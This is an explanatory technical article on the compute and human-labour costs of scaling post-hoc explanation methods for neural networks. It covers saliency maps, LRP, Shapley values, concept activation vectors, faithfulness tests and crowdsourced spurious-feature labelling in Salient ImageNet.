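# Scalability limits of post-hoc explanation methods: saliency maps and concept-based attribution

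## What are post-hoc explanations, and what does scaling them require?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. People need such explanations because modern neural networks are so large. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) puts ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, at 25 million parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model labelled a photograph "horse". Developers can instead build models whose reasons are visible from the start, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls explainable by design. Post-hoc methods are for people who already have a working model and want to keep it.

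The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input mattered to one output. For an image, a saliency map, or heatmap, usually shows these scores as a coloured overlay, with the hottest colours on the pixels that mattered most. Other methods score whole concepts, such as stripes or a watermark. Someone has to compute and interpret either kind of explanation, and how that work grows largely determines whether explanations can serve as a routine check on a model.

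### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

Sebastian Lapuschkin and four co-authors first published the standard example in 2016, in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues returned to it in 2019, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of edges and texture and passes the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above the rest. The 2019 paper's preprint reports average precision, a measure of this ranking, as 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

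The two classifiers' heatmaps had little in common. The network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, while on some images the Fisher vector classifier's were on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner, naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. The organisers had collected the photographs from Flickr automatically, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the competitors noticed the tags for many years.

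Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

### How attribution methods assign scores

The earliest family of methods uses the gradient. Write $f(x)$ for the score that a model gives to "horse" on image $x$. A gradient map gives pixel $i$ the absolute value of $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives, so one backward pass through the model yields the whole map. The map measures sensitivity, and the score can be sensitive to a pixel that contributed little to it. In the preprint's example, a network plays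 Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall. The gradient map peaked around the ball instead of on it, at the places where a ball would have changed the network's estimate most. Gradient maps are also often noisy. SmoothGrad, a common fix, averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

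Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps, takes the output score and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores $R_p$ add up to $f(x)$. It works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ holds a share $R_j$ of the output and passes it down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}} R_j$$

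Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below. It passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second, so the total stays the same. The rule has several variants, which differ, for instance, in how much negative evidence they show, so a user has to choose one for each type of layer. LRP and gradient methods are more closely related than their derivations suggest. Fel notes that one LRP variant gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, provided the network's bias terms and the baseline are all zero.

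Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the model's internals. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one patch at a time with a neutral value and scores the patch by the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{patch covered}})$. Cutting out the copyright tag was a manual occlusion test. Covering single patches can mislead when two patches carry the same information, because the model can still use the one that remains. LIME, which is also widely used, hides many random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches were visible. The weights of that linear model are the attribution. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take a weighted average of each patch's effect over every possible set of other patches. All of these methods run the model many times to produce one map, so producing maps in bulk takes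 a lot of compute. Their results also depend on what the user treats as neutral, since the model may respond to a grey square too.

With this many methods, one prediction can have several different maps. The choice between them should depend on faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Bodria and colleagues describe the usual test, which is to delete features in order of their supposed importance, measure how far the model's performance falls each time, and correlate those drops with the importance scores. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person expects to see. For the Fisher vector classifier, a heatmap centred on the horse would have been more plausible than the one centred on the tag, but it would have been wrong on the tagged images.

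### From one image to a whole class

Each of these maps is a local explanation: it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset. For a linear model the difference hardly matters, since a feature has the same weight whatever the input. In a nonlinear model the important features can change from image to image. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the case of ships, where a network may respond to the wheelhouse in one photograph and to the sails or the bow in another. Averaging the heatmaps does not turn them into a good global explanation, because the average for ships is a warm patch in the middle of the picture. (It worked for the horse tags, which sit in much the same corner every time.)

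*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) criticises saliency maps in general for leaving people to compare pictures by hand. For example, if the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, a person has to go through the pictures to work out how important ears are to the class "cat". The paper's alternative starts from a concept, meaning a property that people can recognise, and the user defines it by collecting examples. In some of the experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

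Take stripes. The user gathers photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the model, and records the activations in one chosen layer. Each photograph is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the stripes. To see whether stripes matter to "zebra", Kim and colleagues compute how the zebra score changes when the activations $f_l(x)$ of an image take a tiny step along the CAV $v$:

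$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer up to the zebra score. The share of zebra images with a positive $S$ is a single number for the whole class, and so a global explanation.

A CAV is specific to one layer of one model, and it also depends on chance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces this to the draw of random photographs and to randomness in training the linear classifier, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random vector. Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields a CAV, Kim and colleagues proposed training it many times, typically 500, against fresh random examples and rejecting concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5, the score expected by chance. Other methods find concepts instead of testing ones that people chose beforehand. CRAFT, which Fel presents, extracts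 recurring concepts from the model's own activations and estimates the importance of each, but a person still has to look at examples and decide what each concept is.

### Spurious features, and why a test set can miss them

The copyright tag is a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious if it is between the label and input features that are not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead uses a probabilistic definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but during deployment it adds none.

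A feature can be spurious under one of these definitions and not another. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so a watery background may keep helping a classifier after deployment. The survey still counts the background as spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the aim were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. This task-based definition is more useful for judging explanations. Under it, measurements on the model alone cannot establish that a feature is spurious, because someone also has to specify what the label is supposed to mean.

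A model that gets correct answers from a spurious feature shows Clever Hans behaviour. The name comes from a horse, famous around 1900, that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' faces. The problem has persisted beyond Fisher vector classifiers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on spurious features as quite common across machine-learning benchmarks, including image backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data.

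A test set usually cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, because the test data come from the same pool as the training data. Suppose a developer shuffles a collection of photographs and sets part of it aside for testing. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, then roughly a fifth of the horse pictures in each part have one, and a classifier that uses the tag does well on both. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) notes that this weakness generally stays out of the results until someone tries data without the correlation. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) deliberately creates this situation with breast MRI scans. In one of its splits, all the tumour images for training and validation come from Caucasian patients and all the tumour-free images come from Asian patients, while the test data lack this link. A model that exploits the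 link can do very well in validation and much worse on the test.

A test set can expose a spurious feature if someone builds it without that feature. But they have to suspect the feature first, and nobody suspected the tags. The main argument for using explanations as a check is that a heatmap can draw attention to a cue nobody had suspected.

### Four kinds of work

Finding the copyright tag took four kinds of work that people often conflate in later arguments about scale. The researchers had to compute the heatmaps, read each one to see that the lower left corner was hot, name what was there, and judge whether a horse classifier may use it. That judgement was easy for the tag, but the same classifier also relied on hurdles at horse shows, water under boats and sky behind aeroplanes, and a reasonable person might accept some of these in some applications.

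For local explanations, the work of computing and reading them grows with the number of predictions. A thousand more images require a thousand more maps, or more if the user wants one for every candidate class. Lapuschkin and colleagues call reading individual heatmaps laborious and costly, and propose clustering them so that people can look at fewer.

The work of naming and judging cues grows mainly with the number of classes. Once someone has recognised the copyright tag, the name applies to every later image with that tag. But another class brings other cues, and someone must judge each cue separately for every class that depends on it. With a thousand classes and ten concepts in each, there are ten thousand concept-class pairs to judge.

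A new dataset may contain cues that nobody has seen before, so all of this work may have to be repeated. Using a new model on the old data requires less rework. The saliency maps must be computed and read again because they describe the old model. The collection of striped photographs can be reused, but the CAV must be recomputed, and any concepts extracted from the old model's activations must be matched or named again. Judgements about whether a cue is valid evidence last longest because they don't depend on the model. For example, a copyright tag is never evidence of a horse, but someone still has to check whether the new model uses it.

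### Audits and output checks

How much of this work is needed depends on the purpose of the explanation. An audit checks, before a model goes into use, whether it relies on anything it should not. Auditors can use a labelled sample, take several weeks, and then decide whether to clean the data, retrain the model or go ahead. An output check tests whether each prediction has a sound basis while the model is in use. It has to finish before anyone acts on the prediction, usually without the right answer being known, and the number of checks depends on how many predictions the model makes. Finding out whether a recruitment tool unfairly weighs certain demographics, one of the aims Fel lists for explanations, is a task for an audit. A clinician who looks at the highlighted region of a scan before trusting a diagnosis is checking an output.

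An audit may need only a few good maps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* observes that a single test image may be enough to expose something like the tag, and occasional poor maps do little harm if the pattern recurs. In an output check, each map must be faithful. People cannot judge every map at high volume, so the check also needs a predefined standard for what a normal prediction of the class is based on.

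A model's audit result is also weak evidence of how it will make its next prediction. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and on some of those the Fisher vector classifier did respond to the horse and rider. An audit must also be repeated when the model changes, so a team that retrains every month has to compute and read a new set of explanations every month, even if most of the old names and verdicts still hold.

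## What does it cost to compute explanations in bulk and to know that they are right?

The simplest way to compare the machine time of explanation methods is to count passes through the model. A forward pass turns an input into an output. A backward pass starts at the output and works back to the input, carrying derivatives or, in LRP, relevance scores. It takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

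A gradient map or an LRP heatmap needs one forward and one backward pass. Integrated Gradients needs both at every step between the blank image and the real one, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Occlusion needs a forward pass for every patch it covers, and LIME needs one for every random set of patches it hides. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) write in *Learn to Rank* that gradient and relevance methods are fast, but many of them work only with particular architectures, and they can favour low-level features such as edges. They add that perturbation methods, such as occlusion and LIME, directly measure what happens when part of the input changes, which gives their scores a firmer causal basis in return for the extra passes.

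### Shapley values

Exact Shapley values are by far the most expensive of these scores. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. For an image, the players are patches, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it can see only the patches in the set $S$. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ patches, patch $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

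The term in square brackets is the effect of adding patch $i$ to the patches in $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the patches in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the patches.

Suppose a horse photograph has two copyright tags, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives each tag a score of 0, because covering one leaves the other visible. The Shapley calculation adds the tags one at a time, and a tag contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. Both orders are equally likely, so each tag scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the output with everything visible and with nothing visible.

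There are $2^n$ sets of $n$ patches, and each set needs its own forward pass. But for a linear model in which missing features count as zero, *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives the Shapley values as $\phi_i = w_i x_i$, the weight times the input, which takes one multiplication per feature. For a deep network, users normally run only a sample of the sets. KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on the sampled sets, and the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many passes. Spreading the samples more evenly helps a little. Fel presents a perturbation method that does this, using a different importance measure called Sobol indices, and halves the computing time of the best methods then available.

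### One million predictions

How much this matters depends on volume. Take a classifier that labels a million images, each cut into 196 patches, and assume that one graphics processor (GPU) completes 1,000 forward passes a second. Assume also that the user wants one map per image, for the predicted class only. The predictions themselves take 17 minutes. The explanations take this long:

| Method | Passes per explanation | Time for one million on one GPU |
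|---|---|---|
| Gradient map or LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 50 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.7 days |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 197 forward | 2.3 days |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 forward | 12 days |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 2,000 forward | 23 days |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 large regions | 1,048,576 forward | 33 years |

The speed and sample sizes are illustrative, and a larger model would take longer in every row. But the work can be split across machines, so a hundred such GPUs would finish the KernelSHAP job in under six hours. For most of these methods, then, the limit is money. The exception is computing exact Shapley values on all 196 patches, which would need about $10^{59}$ passes per image, more than any budget could cover.

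With a thousand classes to explain, a gradient method needs more compute than occlusion. A forward pass produces scores for every class at once, so occlusion can explain all the classes with the same 197 passes, while a gradient method needs a new backward pass for each class. Delay can also affect the choice of method. In an output check at the assumed speed, KernelSHAP would hold up each prediction by two seconds, which may be fine for a scan that a clinician reads later but far too slow for a car.

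### Training a second network to explain the first

Perturbation methods start from scratch on every image, even though the images and the model's responses have a lot in common. An amortised explainer moves the repeated work into training, where a second network learns to turn an input directly into its attribution. Each explanation then takes a single forward pass.

Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, applied this idea to Shapley values. Training draws an input $x$ and a random set of features $S$, runs the original model with only those features visible, and compares the result with the sum of the explainer's scores $g_i(x)$ for the same features. The loss is

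$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x)\Big)^2$$

If training draws the sets with the right probabilities, the scores that minimise this loss are the Shapley values, so training doesn't need exact Shapley values as data. The scores must also sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The explainer can spread any shortfall over its scores, or training can penalise it. Jethani and colleagues report accurate estimates on tabular and image data and a speedup of several orders of magnitude. The correct total is weak evidence of accuracy, because an explainer that swapped the scores of the horse and the copyright tag would still have the right total.

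Amortisation saves a lot of time when the exact computation is slow. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for time series such as heart recordings (ECGs), takes 17.9 seconds to explain one heartbeat exactly. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so explaining a full day's recording would take about three weeks. The amortised version is about a thousand times faster and would take half an hour. Its explanations are less faithful on synthetic data with a weak signal, where a single-pass explainer has little structure to learn.

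Schinagl and colleagues, who propose an amortised explainer of their own, note that the user has to train such an explainer once for each target model. If training took ten GPU-hours, say, KernelSHAP could produce 18,000 explanations in the same time, at two seconds each. Training an explainer would therefore save time on a million predictions, but KernelSHAP would be faster for an audit of a thousand images. Whenever the model changes, the user has to train the explainer again.

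An amortised explainer is itself a neural network, and it can fail in ways that the original method does not. It learns from typical inputs and may generalise badly to unusual ones, where an output check is most needed. A team can compare its scores with slower, more careful ones on a sample, but that only measures the error on inputs like those in the sample.

### Long text

Long prompts also increase the computation needed to explain an answer. A language model's input features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a prompt can hold many thousands of them. Removing the tokens of a 10,000-token document one at a time takes 10,000 forward passes to explain a single answer, and each pass is slower because the document is long. Removing blocks of 150 tokens cuts the number to 67, but shows only which block mattered.

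Integrated Gradients avoids this growth in the number of passes because one backward pass produces a derivative for every token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score each prompt token's contribution to a passage of the output. With 50 steps, the method takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or ten thousand, although each pass takes more compute on the longer prompt.

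*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) takes the amortised route for text classification. It computes reference scores with the most stable sampling estimator it tested, then trains a model based on BERT, a small language model, to reproduce them. A new text needs no perturbed copies at all. But a classifier has a short, fixed list of labels, and a chatbot's answer can be any text, so an explainer for a chatbot would have to take the answer as an input too and learn from far more varied examples. (Attribution graphs, which trace the computation through a language model's internal features, also need someone or something to label those features.)

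### Testing whether a map is faithful

A team that computes a million cheap heatmaps needs some way to test whether they are faithful. The deletion test, in the form that Schinagl and colleagues give, sorts the pixels of an image from most to least important and replaces them with a blank in that order. If $I^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $N$ is now the number of pixels, and $f(\cdot)_t$ is the probability the model gives to class $t$, the result is the average

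$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I^{(k)}\big)_t$$

A low value means the probability dropped quickly, as it should if the top-ranked pixels mattered. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a high value is better. Both tests depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map that makes the tag look ten times as important as the horse gets the same result as one that makes it look slightly more important.

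These tests can take far longer than computing the maps. If a team approximates each average with 100 steps, testing one map takes 200 forward passes. At the speed assumed above, testing a million maps takes 2.3 days, while computing a million gradient maps takes 50 minutes. Teams can instead test a sample, which is reasonable for an audit but gives little evidence that any single map is right in an output check.

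Deletion, like occlusion, can mislead because the model may respond to the grey that replaces the pixels. One remedy is to retrain the model on images with the pixels already removed. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) examines two versions: ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features before retraining, and KEAR, which keeps only those features. Retraining takes a lot of computation because a comparison needs a new training run for each method and each amount of removal. In the paper's experiments, a run takes 30 passes through the data for a small convolutional network and 300 for a larger one, EfficientNet-B0. A retrained network may also find information that the original never used, so the result reflects the data more than the model that needs explaining.

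Another problem arises when an explainer is trained on the metrics used to evaluate it. Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer directly on deletion and insertion, using a differentiable substitute for sorting. They had to rank whole regions and vary the grid during training, partly to stop the explainer from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts. Good deletion results from such an explainer are therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same results from a method that wasn't trained on these metrics.

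Parameter-randomisation tests, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), need much less computation. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and moving down, and recomputes the map after each step. A map that explains what the model learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradients passed, but the crisp maps produced by Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were random. The method was behaving much like an edge detector. One trained model and a few images are enough to detect this failure, so a team can run the test before computing explanations in bulk. Passing proves little, however, because a map of pure noise would also change completely.

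Even an accurate score is easy to misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical link to the target but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose $x_1$ is the true signal plus interference, and $x_2$ is the interference. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. With a signal of 2 and interference of 3, the Shapley values are 5 for $x_1$ and $-3$ for $x_2$, although $x_2$ carries no information about the signal on its own. LIME, Integrated Gradients and LRP also assign importance to suppressors, as does pixel flipping, a deletion test. The paper treats this as a defect. The scores are still faithful, because the model does use $x_2$. But someone checking for spurious features could mistake a useful correction, such as an adjustment for lighting, for a Clever Hans cue, and a deletion test would not reveal the mistake.

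### When methods disagree

Different methods can disagree about one prediction even when none of them has a bug. In the example with two copyright tags, occlusion gave each tag zero and the Shapley calculation gave each 0.5. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one tag from the complete picture, while the Shapley value averages that effect over every state of the picture. Here the Shapley values are better for a user who wants to know whether the classifier depends on tags, and occlusion is right for one who wants to know whether cropping out one tag would change the label. A deletion test can't determine which of these questions the user has in mind.

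Explanations also disagree when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify ECGs, retrained networks on the same data with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for detecting a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on few segments of the recording. The maps may still be faithful, since equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a signal, but an old model's maps are poor substitutes for those of its replacement.

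A method that does well on one dataset or model may do worse on another. The amortised version of *GRAIL*, for example, is as faithful as the exact computation on data with clear structure but less faithful on synthetic data with a weak signal. Researchers developed most perturbation methods on convolutional networks. According to Schinagl and colleagues, the versions for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, usually score whole patches and give coarse maps. A team that changes the model or the data therefore has to repeat its tests as well as its explanations.

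### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each. SHAP (the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP) and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, inferring a model's behaviour from these scores is no better than random guessing in the worst case.

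Suppose a loan model uses only income, with the baseline at 0 and the applicant at 1. Because income is the only input, completeness fixes its score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Let model A be $f(t) = t$. Let model B also start at 0, rise to 1.1 at $t = 0.9$, and then fall, passing through 1 at $t = 1$ and reaching 0.9 at $t = 1.1$. Both models give income a score of 1, but a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Someone who has only the score, however precisely it is computed, has to give the same advice in both cases and is wrong in one.

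The result covers questions people often use attributions to answer: how the model behaves near an input, what an applicant could change to get a different decision, and whether the model relies on a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested methods on real data and found results near chance. They recommend that users first decide what they want to know and then query the model directly. In the loan case, a user would raise and lower the income and watch the output. This can outperform more complex attribution methods, but it can require a lot of compute. If one answer took 1,000 queries, for example, answering the same question for a million predictions would take the GPU in the table 12 days. Direct queries are therefore better suited to following up a suspicion in an audit than to checking every output.

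The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be smoother than model B. The near-chance results on real data weaken this defense of attribution, although they concern particular tasks. Moving the baseline closer to the input is a better defense. With a baseline of 0.95 instead of 0, income scores $0.05$ under model A and $-0.05$ under model B, which removes the ambiguity, at least for changes of about that size. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. In this example they have the correct sign in both models, but they are less reliable for larger changes.

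The copyright tag is also an easier case than the loan. Removing the tag is a move to the baseline, and completeness constrains the scores for such a move. So the theorem is a strong argument against reading SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores as advice about small changes, but a weaker one against using them to find cues that an auditor then removes by hand.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same linear information. The order of two such features is random. The researchers propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. They checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which gives good assurance that the mathematics is correct but not that the definitions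 fit practice. Averaging should give steadier scores, but it multiplies the computation by the size of the ensemble. The averaged scores also explain the ensemble, so a team that deploys a single network still needs an explanation of that network.

### Building the explanation into the model

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, including Adebayo of the 2018 sanity checks, trace these problems to a common cause in their August 2026 paper. They argue that post-hoc methods can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does nothing to tie the model's internal workings to an explanation.

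Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions. The scores must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the intervention must be of a kind that was included in the model's training. Gradients can fail the first condition because they measure tiny changes, while people usually care about large ones. Occlusion and SHAP can fail the second because the model wasn't trained on inputs with grey patches or missing words. The second condition excludes most post-hoc perturbation on ordinary models almost by definition, and even a method that perfectly predicted the effect of deleting the copyright tag could fail it. Still, the argument is right that checking outputs doesn't guarantee faithfulness. An auditor can manage without that guarantee by editing the image to confirm a suspicious heatmap, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, but nobody does this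 for every one of a million predictions.

The alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Just before its output layer, it rewrites its internal state $h$ as the sum

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{k}$ combines concepts with names, $\hat{u}$ combines concepts that the model formed for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts, and from each concept within them. These contributions come almost free with every prediction. Steerling-8B also trained by filling in masked tokens, which gives it a learned way to represent a missing word.

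Pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or 21 days on 320 GPUs. Most of that would be needed to train the language model even without the concept module. The module adds only 4% of the parameters, but labeling the training data from a library of more than 33,000 concepts required running a separate annotation model over about 11 billion passages. Guide Labs, the developer, reports that in its own evaluations the model's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that, across smaller models, the concept module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation, with no sign of a growing penalty.

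Although the sum is exact, concepts account for only 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to an output, and the remainder has no explanation. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could read. Dropping the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the team kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. When the team tried to steer the pretrained model's text by injecting a concept's direction, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, and describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency. A later training phase added practice at steering to address this.

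The exact sum also covers only the last step. It can show that the concept "horse" raised the score of the word "horse", but the layers below determine when that concept becomes active, and they are as opaque as in any other network. If a copyright notice in the prompt activated the concept, the concept scores would still show "horse". Finding the notice would require input attribution, for which Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients. The learned mask gives the method a better starting point than a blank, but the path from the mask to the real word passes through blends of the two that the model was not trained on, and each explanation still takes about 50 passes.

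## How much human work does it take to read saliency maps for a whole dataset?

At the speed assumed above, a single graphics processor can produce a million gradient maps in under an hour, but people still have to look at them. ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, has about 1.28 million training images across 1,000 classes. Reading a heatmap for every image would take years, so researchers who wanted to audit the whole dataset looked for ways to do it with less reading.

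Singla and Feizi, in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), asked people to judge a model's internal features instead of its individual predictions. The ResNet-50 they used has a layer of 2,048 neurons just before its output, and each class score is a weighted sum of those neurons' activations. If a neuron responds to water and has a large weight for "otter", water in a photograph raises the otter score. Once someone has identified the neuron's feature as water, that judgement should apply to every otter photograph that strongly activates the neuron.

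### Five features for each class

The procedure starts with an adversarially trained model, which learned from images containing small changes designed to fool it. This kind of training usually lowers accuracy, but the model's neurons more often respond to things that people can recognise. Singla and Feizi ranked the neurons for each class by

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ on training images that the model assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the neuron's weight for that class. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the score, so it ranks above one with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1, which contributes 0.5. They kept the top five neurons for each class.

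Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then judged what each neuron responded to. They saw the five images that activated it most, a heatmap for each, and a copy of each image that a computer had altered to activate the neuron even more. The altered copies helped when a heatmap covered two things. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy indicated that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers also saw the name of the class, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs of the object. (These heatmaps show where one neuron is active, whereas the maps that exposed the copyright tag showed what contributed to a whole prediction.)

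Five workers judged each neuron. Each worker decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason and a confidence rating. The feature counted as spurious for that class if at least three workers chose a separate object or the background, and as core otherwise.

The wording of the question affected workers' answers. In a trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as something that could be removed without changing the label, and workers marked limbs as spurious for "dog" because a dog is still recognisable without them. The final version asked only whether the feature was part of the object. That question is easier to answer, but the answer doesn't settle whether a model can reasonably use the feature. For example, a flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is reasonable evidence of one when most of the match is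 outside the picture.

Some votes were also close. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the answers for one feature of the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Two workers thought the heatmaps highlighted the animal, and three thought they highlighted the mountain or background, so the feature counted as spurious. One changed vote would have made it core.

### What the workers found

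The first round covered only 232 of the 1,000 classes, because Singla and Feizi considered a full study too expensive. They chose classes on which two models had done especially well or badly. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs as spurious.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the procedure to the other 768 classes. Of the 5,000 pairs in the full set, 4,370 are core and 630 are spurious. At least one feature is spurious in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five are. The true number of spurious features is probably higher, because the list stops at five neurons per class and, in the first round, workers found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than among the top three.

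These labels come from looking at five images per neuron, and they are useful only if the neuron responds to the same thing in other images. The researchers therefore ran a second study. For each pair, they took the 260 training images of the class that activated the neuron most, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 of them, including the five with the weakest activation. Workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing throughout for 95.26% of pairs. The figure was 96.48% for core features but only 86.83% for spurious ones. (The paper gives the pass mark as a majority of the five workers in one place and at least four in another.)

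The lower figure matters more for an audit, because an audit looks for spurious features. About one in eight of those labels failed the check. In the first round, a similar check on only the top 65 images confirmed 95% of the spurious features, so labels may become less reliable further from the images that people saw. The later check was also more demanding, which could account for some of the drop. Neither study checked the remaining four fifths of each class.

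Even so, a small amount of reading produced about 1.1 million masks, which mark the relevant part of an image. The masks came from the 4,216 core features that passed, with 260 images each, and nobody had to outline anything by hand.

### The labour bill

Singla and Feizi paid $0.10 a task, and workers earned about $8 an hour on average, which implies about 80 tasks an hour, or 45 seconds each. The table below is calculated from these two figures, and the last two rows assume that reading a single heatmap also takes 45 seconds.

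| What people read | Judgements | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in each of 232 classes, five readers | 5,800 | 73 | $580 |
| Five features in each of 1,000 classes, five readers | 25,000 | 310 | $2,500 |
| Five features in each of 1,000 classes, one reader | 5,000 | 63 | $500 |
| One heatmap per training image, one reader | 1.28 million | 16,000 | $128,000 |
| One heatmap per training image, five readers | 6.4 million | 80,000 | $640,000 |

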